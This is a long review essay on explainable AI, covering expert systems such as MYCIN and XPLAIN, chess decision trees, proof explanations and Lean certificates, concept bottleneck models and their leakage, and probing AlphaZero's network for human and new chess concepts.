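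Everyone learned what a pair was and practised on nine positions with the correct answers provided. Half of the participants also saw explanations based on the program's rules. The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group.

| Task | Predicted effect of the explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | No benefit, because the rule saves no effort | No clear effect |
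| Win in two moves | Benefit | Better play than without it (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Harm, because it takes seven rules | Play got worse (p = 0.005) |

The results match the predictions, but they are weaker support than they seem. Ai and colleagues estimated the limit on complexity from how much of the strategy participants could describe after playing, rather than setting it in advance. Their estimates were two rules for the online group and four for a group of students. With only three tasks, many other theories would fit as well, including the simple idea that explanations help most with problems of medium difficulty.

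Explanations had no significant effect in the student group, which had only nine people in the main comparison, two of whom received none. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect either. Ai and colleagues think the adults knew the game too well and the schoolchildren had too much to take in.

Counting symbols also has problems. A named object adds one point for each character in its name, so changing "x" to "cross" would make a rule look harder, even if readers found it clearer. Ai and colleagues also ignore the work a person does to evaluate a basic term. Counting the pairs on a board takes a person some time, but they score it the same as any other term of the same length.

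The limit on effort still gives the lender a reason to write "40 percent or less" instead of listing its weights, because the applicant then has only one comparison to make.

### How much information does an explanation need?

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) describes a navigation system that sends a driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because it has received a traffic message about an accident. The system's message log contains the reason, but in a form that only an engineer could use. A symbol on the map would be enough for most drivers.

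Bohlender and Köhl point out that an explanation has to carry the relevant information, so information theory sets a minimum length for it, and therefore a minimum time to take it in. They don't calculate this minimum, but it is easy to do in simple cases. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. If the driver can think of eight equally likely reasons for the detour, the explanation needs at least three bits, but one is enough if a radio report has already narrowed the reasons down to two.

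Measured this way, an explanation's length depends on what the recipient already knows. "Debt payments take up 50 percent of your income" gives the applicant 0 bits if she already knows her debt ratio. If she thought the highest acceptable ratio was equally likely to be any whole percentage from 0 to 49, telling her that it is 40 percent gives her log₂ 50 bits, or about 5.6.

The minimum is still a poor guide to how long an explanation should be. The navigation system could show "7" to mean "accident", which would use very little space, but only a driver who had memorized the code would understand it. The log and the map symbol can both convey that there has been an accident, but the number of bits doesn't measure how easy each one is to read.

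Information theory can also treat an explanation as a form of compression that is allowed to lose some detail. One then looks for the message with the lowest total cost:

> cost = length + λ × expected error

where λ is the price of an error. For the lender, let length be the number of facts, and let the error be the probability that a random applicant with these facts would get the loan. Giving no facts then costs 0.82λ, the debt ratio alone costs 1 + 0.625λ, income and debt ratio cost 2 + 0.25λ, and all three facts cost 3.

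If λ is below about 3.5, saying nothing scores best. Between 3.5 and 4, giving income and debt ratio scores best, and above 4, giving all three facts does. Giving the debt ratio alone never scores best. The formula gives an exact answer only after someone decides how many extra facts it is worth including to avoid an error, much as a sufficient reason depends on the choice of δ. Counting words or seconds of reading time instead of facts would give different answers.

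### Simulating the reader

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built a computer model of how people use two kinds of explanation. "Rules" are a small decision tree, and "weights" are a formula like the lender's. They first asked 24 students to think aloud while using both, and identified seven strategies. For example, some students did rough multiplication and addition, while others only remembered which factors counted for or against a result.

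Their model, CoXAM, has a memory in which facts are easier to recall if it has used them often and recently. It chooses between strategies by weighing accuracy against time:

> value = probability of success − γ × expected time

where γ is how much a person minds spending time. Reading an item takes one second, and a mental calculation takes two.

The researchers then tested 340 people with explanations of two neural networks, one that rated wines and one that sorted mushrooms into edible and poisonous. People first predicted what a network would decide, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. Neither kind of explanation was always better:

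- For mushrooms, with the explanation in view, people were right 78.7 percent of the time with rules and 65.6 percent with weights.
- For wine, from memory, they were right 72.3 percent of the time with weights and 63.9 percent with rules.

Hiding the rules lowered accuracy for both wine and mushrooms, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. This suggests that a loan officer working from memory might do better with weights, and someone with a letter in front of them might do as well or better with rules.

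People also tried to change one figure so that the network would reverse its decision, which is close to what a refused applicant wants to do. For wine, they succeeded 43.6 percent of the time with weights and 26.8 percent with rules. The rules did worse partly because the tree's thresholds did not match the points where the network changed its decision.

Whether participants saw three weights or six, or a tree with two levels or three, had no significant effect on their accuracy. Counting weights or levels would therefore not have predicted who did well.

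CoXAM reproduced the accuracy of people's predictions with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points across 12 combinations of network, explanation and visibility. For people's attempts to reverse a decision, the error was 5.5 points. But the researchers had first adjusted the model to each person's answers, so the results show that it can describe people's behaviour but not whether it can forecast how new readers will do. When the explanations were rules about mushrooms, a plain decision tree with some random error did slightly better than CoXAM on a measure that penalizes extra adjustable settings.

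Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that designers could use CoXAM to find how many factors an explanation can include before adding another no longer helps. This would directly calculate the right amount of detail, but they have not yet tried it, and they say designers would still need to check the results with real users.

The model also leaves out what readers already knew about wine or mushrooms, and tracks only what they have learned about an explanation. In the think-aloud study, the researchers replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2" to keep such knowledge out. They also excluded another 300 people from the main study who failed a simple comprehension check, but a lender writes to everyone who applies, including people who would have failed it.

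## What must a system represent internally to explain its reasoning?

Choosing the right level of detail only helps if the system contains information worth explaining. Programmers ran into this problem with expert systems, which apply rules supplied by specialists to questions in a field such as medicine. The rules use the specialists' own words, so they should be easy to explain.

### A trace of the rules

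MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, diagnosed infections such as meningitis and recommended drugs. It worked backwards from a goal. To identify the organism causing an infection, it looked for rules with conclusions about organisms, then asked the doctor for the information those rules needed. It kept a trace of the rules it used. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) describes how a doctor could type WHY to move up this trace from a question to the goal behind it, or HOW to move down from a conclusion to the rules that led to it.

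*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times. The first answer is a rule that connects compromised hosts with a suppressed immune system, and the second connects a suppressed immune system with taking steroids. The third is a rule that meningitis patients on steroids may be infected with *E. coli* or one of two other bacteria.

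These answers are faithful, because the rules did lead to the question. But a doctor could not learn from them what steroids have to do with *E. coli*. Steroids weaken the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. MYCIN did not contain this fact, and it answered every WHY with the rule that needed the information.

When Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, he found that much of the reasoning behind them was missing. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN could apply the rule without this information, so nobody had included it. Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar example, a rule for combining two antibiotics that leaves out the fact that they reinforce each other.

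MYCIN also didn't record why it did things in a certain order. The steroid rule checks whether the infection is meningitis before checking whether it is bacterial. The person who wrote the rule had a reason for this order, but the rule doesn't contain it. In other cases, the order had no reason behind it. MYCIN tried rules in the order in which people had entered them, so if it asked about alcoholism before steroids, the only true explanation was that the alcoholism rule had a lower number.

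Some conditions in MYCIN's rules were included only to prevent silly questions. One rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition stopped MYCIN from asking whether children were alcoholic, but someone reading the rule might think that age affected the diagnosis.

The missing reasons can be hard to get from specialists. Clancey found that doctors very often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed, or did so slowly and tentatively. They had stopped thinking about the intermediate reasoning steps because these hardly ever changed from one patient to the next.

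Clancey's own remedy was to connect each rule to a more general idea. In one rule, a white blood cell count below 2.5 units points to *E. coli* and two other bacteria. Clancey would explain that a low count means a weakened immune system, and that people with weakened defences catch infections from bacteria already in their bodies. This explanation relates an unfamiliar rule to something the student already understands, without any chemistry. A demonstration program did this for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis by restating their conditions in terms of how an infection develops, including how the organism enters the body and where it travels.

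Clancey argued against replacing the rules with these causal steps. Doctors usually can't observe how an organism entered the body, and often work it out only after making the diagnosis. A program that had to confirm every step would be worse at diagnosis. So a system may need two representations, one for solving problems and another for explaining the solutions.

### Storing the reasons from the start

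*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in large amounts. The program reduced the dose for patients with high blood calcium by multiplying it by 0.75. It could translate this step into English, but it couldn't explain why calcium mattered, because its programmers had used that knowledge to write the program without including it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why baking powder is in the recipe.

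The translations also included steps that had nothing to do with medicine. When the program explained how it had checked a patient's thyroid, it listed four actions, three of which only updated its records. Swartout thought these would confuse doctors more than help them.

His solution, a system called XPLAIN, was to have a computer write the digitalis program and record its reasons. It started with two kinds of knowledge. The first was a set of facts, for example that high calcium and too much digitalis can both cause a dangerous heart rhythm. The second was a set of general principles, such as giving less of a drug to patients who have a condition that makes its harmful effects more likely. XPLAIN then worked as follows:

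1. It started with the goal of administering digitalis and broke it down into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate poisoning.
2. For this goal it found the principle about harmful effects, and searched the facts for conditions that fitted it. High calcium and low potassium both did.
3. It wrote the instructions that check for each condition and reduce the dose.
4. It recorded which goal each instruction served and where it came from.

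When a doctor asked why the program was reducing a dose, XPLAIN could trace the instruction back to the principle and the fact about calcium. This answer is faithful because the program contains the instruction for that reason.

Swartout and others developed this idea further in a framework called Explainable Expert Systems. In *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris describes a test program that suggested improvements to code in the programming language Lisp, such as replacing the command "setq" with "setf". An ordinary expert system would have contained this suggestion as a rule. The new framework derived it from the goal of making code easier to maintain, a definition that counts replacing a command with a more general one as such an improvement, and the fact that setf is more general than setq.

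If a user asked why, the program answered that its goal was to make the code easier to maintain, and that this replacement would do so. If the user asked why again, it explained that setf is the more general command. MYCIN would have treated the second "why" as a question about the next goal up, and explained the reason for making the code easier to maintain. The newer program interpreted the question correctly because it had kept a record of its explanation as well as its reasoning. The same record helped it find a different explanation, such as an example, for a user who hadn't understood the first one.

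A stored reason can still be a bad one. Paris acknowledges that some programmers would disagree that setf makes code easier to maintain, and adds that they especially need to see the reasoning. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, later made the point more generally. In the 1970s, he and his colleagues had thought that an explanation of a rule objectively documents why the rule is correct. He came to see it as an after-the-fact account that helps people to interpret why someone wrote the rule and to improve it.

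### Horacek's comparison of five methods

Horacek thought this approach had worked for expert systems but doubted it would work for methods less like human reasoning. He compared five kinds of system and named the main weakness of each and a possible remedy. The table relates these weaknesses to his requirements of focus, audience vocabulary and level of detail.

| Method | Main weakness | Remedy |
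|---|---|---|
| Rules, including theorem provers | Granularity | Translate the reasoning to a higher level |
| Constraint systems | Focus, in part | Search further for better reasons |
| Decision trees | Vocabulary | Favour human concepts when building the tree |
| Bayesian networks | Vocabulary, because of the numbers | Describe the numbers in words |
| Neural networks | Focus, and the other two as well | Vary the input and watch the output |

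A constraint system searches for a solution that meets a list of conditions, such as a hospital rota that gives every nurse enough rest. The conditions are usually in ordinary terms, so vocabulary isn't a problem. But an explanation may be incomplete, because the program saves time by rejecting a solution at the first condition it violates. Suppose a nurse asks why she can't have Friday off, and the program's explanation is that the ward needs two senior nurses that day. She finds a senior colleague to replace her, only to learn that the swap would break the rules on rest, which the program hadn't checked. Horacek suggests checking further conditions just for the explanation, although this takes extra computing time.

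He also points out that people seldom ask a constraint system to justify a solution it has found, since the answer is that the solution meets all the conditions. A list of the conditions that the solution only just meets would be more informative. For the rota, this would show where one nurse calling in sick could cause trouble.

A Bayesian network represents how events depend on each other, with a probability for each dependency. Suppose 2 percent of patients have a disease, and a test detects 90 percent of cases but is also positive for 10 percent of healthy people. Among 1,000 patients, 18 sick and 98 healthy people will test positive, so someone with a positive result has about a 16 percent chance of having the disease. A program can print this calculation, but many patients would prefer to read, "You probably don't have the disease, because most people who test positive are healthy."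 Horacek mentions research by Carenini and Moore in which users preferred descriptions in words to precise graphics, though this doesn't show that they understood the words better.

For neural networks, Horacek could suggest only running the network again with slightly different inputs, or comparing its output with the closest alternatives. The invented lender's small network shows what this can achieve. It gives the refused applicant 30 points, and if only her debt ratio changes, the results are:

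| Debt ratio | First layer | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (10, 2) | 30 | Refuse |
| 46% | (10.8, 0.8) | 39.2 | Refuse |
| 45% | (11, 0.5) | 41.5 | Accept |

The lender can now truthfully tell her that a debt ratio of 45 percent would have been enough, even though nobody can put the numbers in the first layer into words. This is a focused answer to one question she might ask, but it doesn't give a line of reasoning or show whether the network would treat other applicants the same way. With three inputs, the lender could try many combinations. With thousands, someone has to decide which changes are worth trying, which Horacek considered a difficult problem in itself.

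### A chess tree that players could not follow

A program that uses a decision tree can justify a result by listing the tests on the path that led to it. It can explain why it didn't reach another result by naming a test where the path led away from that result. Horacek objects that the tests may mean nothing to people, because the method that builds the tree chooses them for efficiency.

His example is an experiment by Michalski and Negri (1977) with a chess ending in which one player has a king and a pawn and the other has only a king. The first player wins by getting the pawn safely to the far end of the board, where it becomes a queen. Michalski and Negri had a program learn trees that separate won positions from drawn ones. The tree it learned from the positions of the pieces alone was compact, but players found it obscure.

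They then biased the program towards concepts players use. One was the "square of the pawn", an area the defending king must be able to enter to catch a running pawn. Another was the "opposition", in which the kings face each other with one square between them and the player who has to move is usually at a disadvantage. The new tree was less economical, but according to Horacek it was much easier to understand.

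Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, measured the drawbacks of this kind of readability. He studied the same ending and a harder one, in which a king and a pawn close to promotion face a king and a rook. The harder ending has 209,718 legal positions. Chess experts helped divide the problem into smaller questions, such as whether Black can delay the pawn by threatening two things at once. A program then learned a small tree for each of the nine questions. For comparison, it also learned single large trees from the same basic tests, with about 96 nodes on average. Both kinds of tree classified every position correctly.

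The large trees took 15.5 percent less computing to run, measured as time multiplied by memory. Shapiro thought the small trees' extra computing might be a small drawback to accept for a result people could understand. In the easier ending, the set of small trees took less computing than the average large tree but more than the best one.

Both kinds of tree used the same basic tests, so the right vocabulary was not enough to make a tree readable. Shapiro concluded that people can follow a tree if it is a simple chain of no more than about seven tests. The experts' questions kept the trees close to this length and gave each group of tests a purpose.

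The questions also reduced the number of examples the program needed. It learned the nine small trees from only 61 example positions, but needed 175 to learn a large tree that was always right. Large trees that it learned from the same 61 examples classified only 72 percent of positions correctly. So the experts' way of dividing the problem contained a lot of knowledge about chess, which in this case helped both people and the program.

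Shapiro's program could also print each question and its answer as it went through the trees. After the small trees reached 99.99 percent accuracy, these printouts helped him correct the last 15 errors in under two hours. Similarly subtle errors had earlier taken roughly twenty times as long.

Named concepts also caused problems. In two positions where White was already checkmated, the program correctly reported that White had not won, but for the wrong reason, because earlier tests about a king in the corner and a king in check had caught them. An explanation citing those tests would have been faithful to the program but odd to any chess player. In the easier ending, Shapiro repeatedly adjusted the tests to remove errors, and some became so complicated that he called them opaque inside. A player might recognize the name of such a test without knowing what it now measured.

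Shapiro's evidence that people can understand the small trees is his own judgement and that of the experts he worked with. He didn't check whether a group of players could understand them, but he showed one chess master, Danny Kopec, three versions of an explanation for the same position. Kopec preferred the shortest, which left out every test that had not affected the result.

### One inference at three levels

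Theorem provers are programs that search for mathematical proofs. Every step they take follows strict rules, so their reasoning is completely explicit, but it can be very hard to read. A simple proof is that 12 is a multiple of 4, and the multiples of 4 are a subset of the even numbers, so 12 is even. By definition, A is a subset of B if everything in A is also in B.

Many provers use a method called resolution. They rewrite each statement as a list of alternatives, assume that the conclusion is false, and cancel opposites until they reach a contradiction. The definition becomes "A is not a subset of B, or x is not in A, or x is in B." The prover adds the assumption "12 is not even" and continues:

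1. A is not a subset of the even numbers, or 12 is not in A.
2. The multiples of 4 are not a subset of the even numbers, because 12 is a multiple of 4.
3. This contradicts what we were told, so 12 is even.

Natural deduction is closer to how people argue, because it moves forward from what is known. But it spells out every logical step:

1. Put the multiples of 4 in place of A in the definition.
2. Put the even numbers in place of B. The definition now reads: the multiples of 4 are a subset of the even numbers if, and only if, every multiple of 4 is even.
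3. Keep only one direction of this: if they are a subset, every multiple of 4 is even.
4. They are a subset, so every multiple of 4 is even.
5. In particular, if 12 is a multiple of 4, then 12 is even.
6. 12 is a multiple of 4, so 12 is even.

Mathematicians usually write at the assertion level, where each step applies a definition or theorem that the reader already knows. At this level, the argument that 12 is even takes one step: "12 is even by the definition of a subset, since it is a multiple of 4 and the multiples of 4 are a subset of the even numbers."

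Horacek says the problem with theorem provers is mainly granularity. In this example, though, the resolution proof has only half as many steps as the natural deduction proof. It is hard to read because it works backwards from a false assumption and because the definition is no longer in its familiar form. Horacek also mentions the second problem, noting that the connection with the original axioms largely disappears.

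He cites a procedure by Xiaorong Huang (1994) that automatically translates proofs to the assertion level. It finds groups of small logical steps that together apply a single definition or theorem, and replaces each group with one step that names that definition or theorem. In the example, it would replace all six steps of natural deduction with "by the definition of a subset". If a reader wants to check the result, a program can expand the single step back into the smaller ones.

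But a single step can be too big. The same definition implies that 7 is not a multiple of 4, because 7 is not even. This is also a single step at the assertion level, but many people find it harder because they have to reason from what is not the case. Horacek recommends breaking such steps down further, as in "If 7 were a multiple of 4, it would be even, but it isn't." Elsewhere, a proof can leave steps out. "12 is even because it is a multiple of 4" omits the fact about subsets, which most readers will supply without noticing. Horacek reports that researchers understood individual omissions of this kind fairly well, but not how to combine them in a long proof.

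### What a proof certificate leaves out

By 2026, AI systems were producing many mathematical proofs, often with code in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called a kernel checks the code and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions. Acceptance by the kernel is very strong evidence that the formal statement is true, and mathematicians can rely on it without reading the proof.

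People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, because the type of natural numbers has no negative members. One can therefore prove that a − b is never negative when a and b are natural numbers. The proof is correct, but someone who reads the statement as ordinary arithmetic, where 2 − 3 = −1, will draw a false conclusion.

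A certificate is also not written for people to read. In Lean, the inference about 12 can consist of two names side by side, one for the fact about subsets and one for the fact that 12 is a multiple of 4. This is shorter than any of the three versions above and much less helpful to a beginner. A single command can also prove a step by automatic search without showing how. The kernel checks every step in the same way, so its result doesn't show which of a thousand steps contains the new idea.

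Mathematicians want to know that idea because they may be able to reuse it. In 1976, Appel and Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, but many mathematicians were dissatisfied with the proof. William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that this was mainly because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, rather than because they doubted it.

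Reports from mathematicians who have worked closely with machine proofs suggest that people can understand these proofs with extra work. In 1996, a theorem prover solved the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open for about sixty years. The proof was a short series of very long equations. Louis Kauffman had every step in front of him, but to understand the proof he needed a new representation, so he rewrote the equations in a notation of nested boxes that made their patterns visible.

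Peter Scholze asked other mathematicians to formalize a difficult theorem of his in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, because he wasn't entirely sure of the argument. In 2021 he reported that through this work he had also come to understand what made the proof succeed. But this insight came from people discussing and reorganizing the proof as they wrote the code. A mathematician who only receives a finished certificate from an AI system doesn't go through that process.

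In 2017, Horacek described proof sketches and proof ideas, which are explanations above the assertion level, as essentially unexplored. Language models can now write them on request. But the kernel checks only the formal proof, not the English summary, so a sketch can misdescribe a correct proof. Huang's method avoids this problem because each of its larger steps stands for smaller ones that a computer can check. A sketch could get some of the same protection by naming the formal lemma behind each claim, although readers would still have to judge whether it had picked out the important ones.

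### Forcing a network to use named concepts

Researchers can look for human concepts in a network after training, or they can require the network to use such concepts from the start. A concept bottleneck model takes the second approach. Koh and colleagues introduced the name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The first part of the model scores an input, such as a photograph of a bird, on each concept in a fixed list, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak". The second part uses only these scores to name the species.

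For training, people have to label each example with its concepts as well as the right answer. One way to train both parts together is to minimize

> error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With a small λ, the model can get concepts wrong if this improves its answers. Another way is to train the two parts separately.

This design makes some explanations easy. A user can see that the model chose a species because of the black wings and the hooked beak. If the wings are actually brown, the user can correct that score and get a new answer. The chess program with human concepts worked similarly, but Shapiro and his colleagues had to program each concept by hand, whereas a concept bottleneck model learns to recognize the concepts from examples.

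How much accuracy a bottleneck model loses depends on whether its list of concepts contains enough information. Koh and colleagues tested such models on identifying 200 species of birds. An ordinary network was right about 83 percent of the time, a bottleneck model with jointly trained parts about 80 percent, and models with separately trained parts about 76 percent. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, the bottleneck models did at least as well as an ordinary network. Doctors grade knees by features such as bone spurs and narrowed joints, so the list of concepts may have covered most of what mattered.

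A harder problem is leakage, where the concept scores carry information unrelated to the concepts. Suppose the invented lender trains a model in two parts. The first part reads bank statements and scores concepts such as "heavy debts" from 0 to 1, and the second part decides using only those scores. Two applicants have equally heavy debts but live in different districts, and the first part scores one 0.90 and the other 0.94. If the second part accepts scores below 0.92, it accepts the first applicant and refuses the second. The explanation for the refusal would be "heavy debts", but the two decisions differed because of the applicants' addresses.

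This can happen without anyone intending it. If addresses help predict who repays, training rewards the model for passing that information on, and the decimals of a concept score can carry it. The lender could round each score to 0 or 1, so that both applicants get a 1 for heavy debts. But rounding also removes useful differences between moderate and extreme debts, and errors in the rounded scores can still depend on the address. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) reports that the natural remedies for leakage do not fully work.

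Leakage resembles the problem with Shapiro's adjusted chess tests, which kept their names but became harder to understand. Shapiro could still read the code of his tests, but the first part of a concept bottleneck model is an ordinary neural network. The model therefore explains a decision in terms of concepts but cannot explain how it recognized them.

### Build explanations in, or add them later?

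Building explanations into a system works best when people already know the principles behind good decisions. Swartout could write down why calcium matters for digitalis, and chess players could name the patterns that decide an ending. This takes a lot of work. Shapiro's harder ending involved only four pieces but took ten weeks, not counting the time spent developing the tools. For a problem such as predicting repayment from thousands of bank records, it may be that nobody knows the principles, and a list of familiar concepts could leave out whatever makes the predictions accurate.

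A less accurate system may give better results if people can work with it. Shapiro describes a steel mill where productivity fell in 1975 after it installed a highly automated control system. An investigation found that the operators didn't fully understand the system, so they intervened only when something was clearly going wrong, too late to prevent the loss.

Adding an explanation later doesn't change the system's performance, but how far people can trust the explanation depends on whether anything ties it to the original reasoning. Huang's translation can be trusted because a computer can check each step of the new proof. Rerunning the lender's network can reliably show that a certain change would have led to a different decision, but there is no similar check on a fluent account of why the network refused someone.

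Some researchers want to give systems an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a field and their relationships. In *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023) give the example of a university ontology in which every professor is a researcher and every researcher is a person, so a program can choose the more general or more specific term to suit its audience. An ontology can help with vocabulary and level of detail whether the explanation is built in or added later. But if the lender's network had really based its decision on an address and the explanation gave a different reason, an ontology could improve the explanation's wording but not correct the reason.

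The lender could also combine the two approaches, using a short formula with named factors for most applications and the network for cases that the formula can't settle. It could then give full reasons to the first group of applicants, and tell the second group which changes would have led to a different result. It should first measure how many more decisions the network gets right than the formula, because in Shapiro's endings and in the X-rays of knees, systems that used human concepts were just as accurate.

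## Can concepts that a machine has learned be taught to people?

Explanations from a concept bottleneck model use concepts that people chose for it, but a network that learns a game by itself isn't given any. In 2017, Horacek had doubts about explaining Go and chess programs because they lacked explicit human concepts, and he called neural networks the most "explanation-resistant" of the methods he compared. Researchers have since found many familiar concepts inside game-playing networks, and some that may be new even to world champions.

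### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

AlphaZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Its neural network takes a position, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates how the game will end. A search then uses the network to explore sequences of moves and replies before the program moves.

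McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the network. They treated a concept as any formula that turns a position into a number. A simple one gives 1 if a player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. For harder ones, such as king safety, they borrowed formulas from Stockfish, a chess program whose programmers had written such ideas into its code. They then trained what researchers call a linear probe:

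1. They took positions from human games and calculated the concept's value in each.
2. They ran AlphaZero's network on the same positions and recorded its activation at one layer, a list of 16,384 numbers.
3. A computer looked for weights that turn this list into the concept's value as accurately as possible.
4. They tested the weights on 30,000 new positions.
5. They repeated all this for the other layers, and for versions of the network saved during training.

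If z is the activation, c the concept's value and b a constant, the third step minimises

> average of (w · z + b − c)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the weights in w)

where w · z means multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding up the results. The second term keeps most weights at zero, so that the probe uses only a few of the 16,384 numbers. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe gives a probability instead. The weights w are a concept vector, a direction in the activations that tracks the concept.

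The invented lender's small network shows how this can work when no single number stands for the concept. The two numbers in its first layer are

- A = 0.5 × income − 0.2 × debt ratio + years in job
- B = −0.1 × income + 0.3 × debt ratio − 2 × years in job

The years cancel out in 2A + B, which leaves 0.9 × income − 0.1 × debt ratio. So the direction (2, 1) tracks income closely, as long as the network doesn't cut off A or B at zero.

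A probe has to be simple, since a complicated one could work out the concept from the positions of the pieces alone. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the raw board, an untrained network and random values. If a probe does much better on the trained network than on these, training must have made the concept easier to read.

Probes could recover many concepts. A longer version of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), reports that after 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe at the tenth layer could account for over 75 percent of the variation in Stockfish's overall assessment of a position. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Some concepts, especially those involving pawns, were hard to recover, and a few could not be recovered at all.

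Horacek was therefore too pessimistic about what lies between input and output, but he was right that the concepts are not explicit. Nothing in the network labels a direction as king safety, and the researchers could find that direction only because they already had a formula for king safety.

### Readable concepts and used concepts

A probe can find a concept that has no effect on the output. Suppose the first layer of the lender's network also contained the applicant's age, and the last layer multiplied it by zero. A probe would recover her age perfectly, but her age would never affect a decision. A probe can also find something correlated with a concept instead of the concept itself. If older applicants tend to have been in their jobs longer, a probe for age could do fairly well by detecting years in the job.

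McGrath and colleagues explain why it is hard in chess to test a concept by changing it and seeing whether the output changes. Suppose a queen is under attack but is also shielding its own king. Moving the queen to safety would put the king in check, changing two concepts at once. Researchers could alter the activation instead, but they might create a list of numbers that no real position would give, and the later layers might then produce meaningless results.

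McGrath and colleagues tested AlphaZero indirectly by predicting its assessments from human concepts. When they used only the difference in the number of each kind of piece, the weight for each piece settled close to the value that beginners learn, with a queen worth far more than a pawn. When they used six broader concepts, the value of the pieces mattered first, and king safety, mobility and threats gained much weight only after about 32,000 training steps.

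Before seeing the other results, one of the researchers, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, also compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. Two different methods therefore suggest that king safety matters to AlphaZero's play, though neither proves that the network uses the direction the probe found.

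Stockfish's "imbalance" score rates how well each side's mix of pieces works together. A probe could recover this score from early layers of AlphaZero's network but not from the last layer before its two outputs, and the score hardly helped to predict AlphaZero's assessments. Imbalance may be irrelevant to the network, or it may be an intermediate step that later layers use and then discard.

This ambiguity also affects a stronger claim about a different chess network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level without search. Their best probes recognized concepts such as control of the centre about 80 to 85 percent of the time in early layers, but accuracy typically fell to between 50 and 65 percent by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the network drifts towards "alien"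 representations. The drop could also occur because layers close to the output have to select a move, and may no longer need the concepts that earlier layers used to assess the position.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Accuracy fell by between 1 and 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the type of probe. They infer that the network relies on memorized patterns instead of understanding principles. The results fit that explanation, but the probes were also trained on standard chess, so some of the drop may come from the probes rather than the network.

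### Looking for concepts that people don't have

A probe can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, wanted to find concepts that nobody had thought of looking for. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task, with everything irrelevant removed.

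The researchers first asked which layers were worth searching. The network's activations varied in more independent directions for AlphaZero's own games than for grandmasters' games (8,269 against 7,857 at layer 19, and 6,771 against 6,544 at the layer that produces the move probabilities). These differences are small, but they suggested that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games don't. The researchers then picked positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves, so whatever made the difference had to be something the program learned late.

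For each position, AlphaZero's search provides a line it chose and others it rejected. If the chosen line follows a plan, some concept should be more present along that line than along the rejected ones. The researchers looked for the vector v that solves

> minimise the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ is the activation after a given number of moves along the chosen line, and z⁻ the activation at the same point along a rejected one. (A vector of zeros meets this condition trivially, so a working version has to exclude it.)

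Suppose a layer had only three numbers. Along the chosen line they are (2, 5, 1) and then (2, 6, 3), and along the rejected line they are (2, 3, 4) and then (3, 2, 3). Only the second number is higher in the chosen line both times, so v = (0, 1, 0) is a candidate concept. When a plan is meant to prevent something, the concept's value should instead be lower in the chosen line. Schut and colleagues also compared the chosen line with rejected lines that branched off a few moves later, which makes it less likely that a vector fits by accident or mixes several concepts.

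This produced many vectors, and a lot of them were useless. Some applied to a single position, and others stood for things players already knew. To find the useful ones, the researchers tested whether another network could learn from them:

1. They collected further positions in which the same vector separated the chosen line from a rejected one. They call these prototypes.
2. As a student, they took the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes.
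3. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
4. They tested it on the rest, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts. Students learned the rest much faster from prototypes than from random positions. With a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of training against itself.

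The last filter tested novelty. The researchers found the main directions in which activations vary across AlphaZero's games, did the same for human games, and tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set separately. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error no matter how many directions were used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

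A concept counts as "new" if it fits poorly with how AlphaZero's network represents the games people have played. A grandmaster might understand an idea but think it too risky to play. The filter can't distinguish such an idea from an unknown one, so the best evidence of novelty is how strong players react to the positions.

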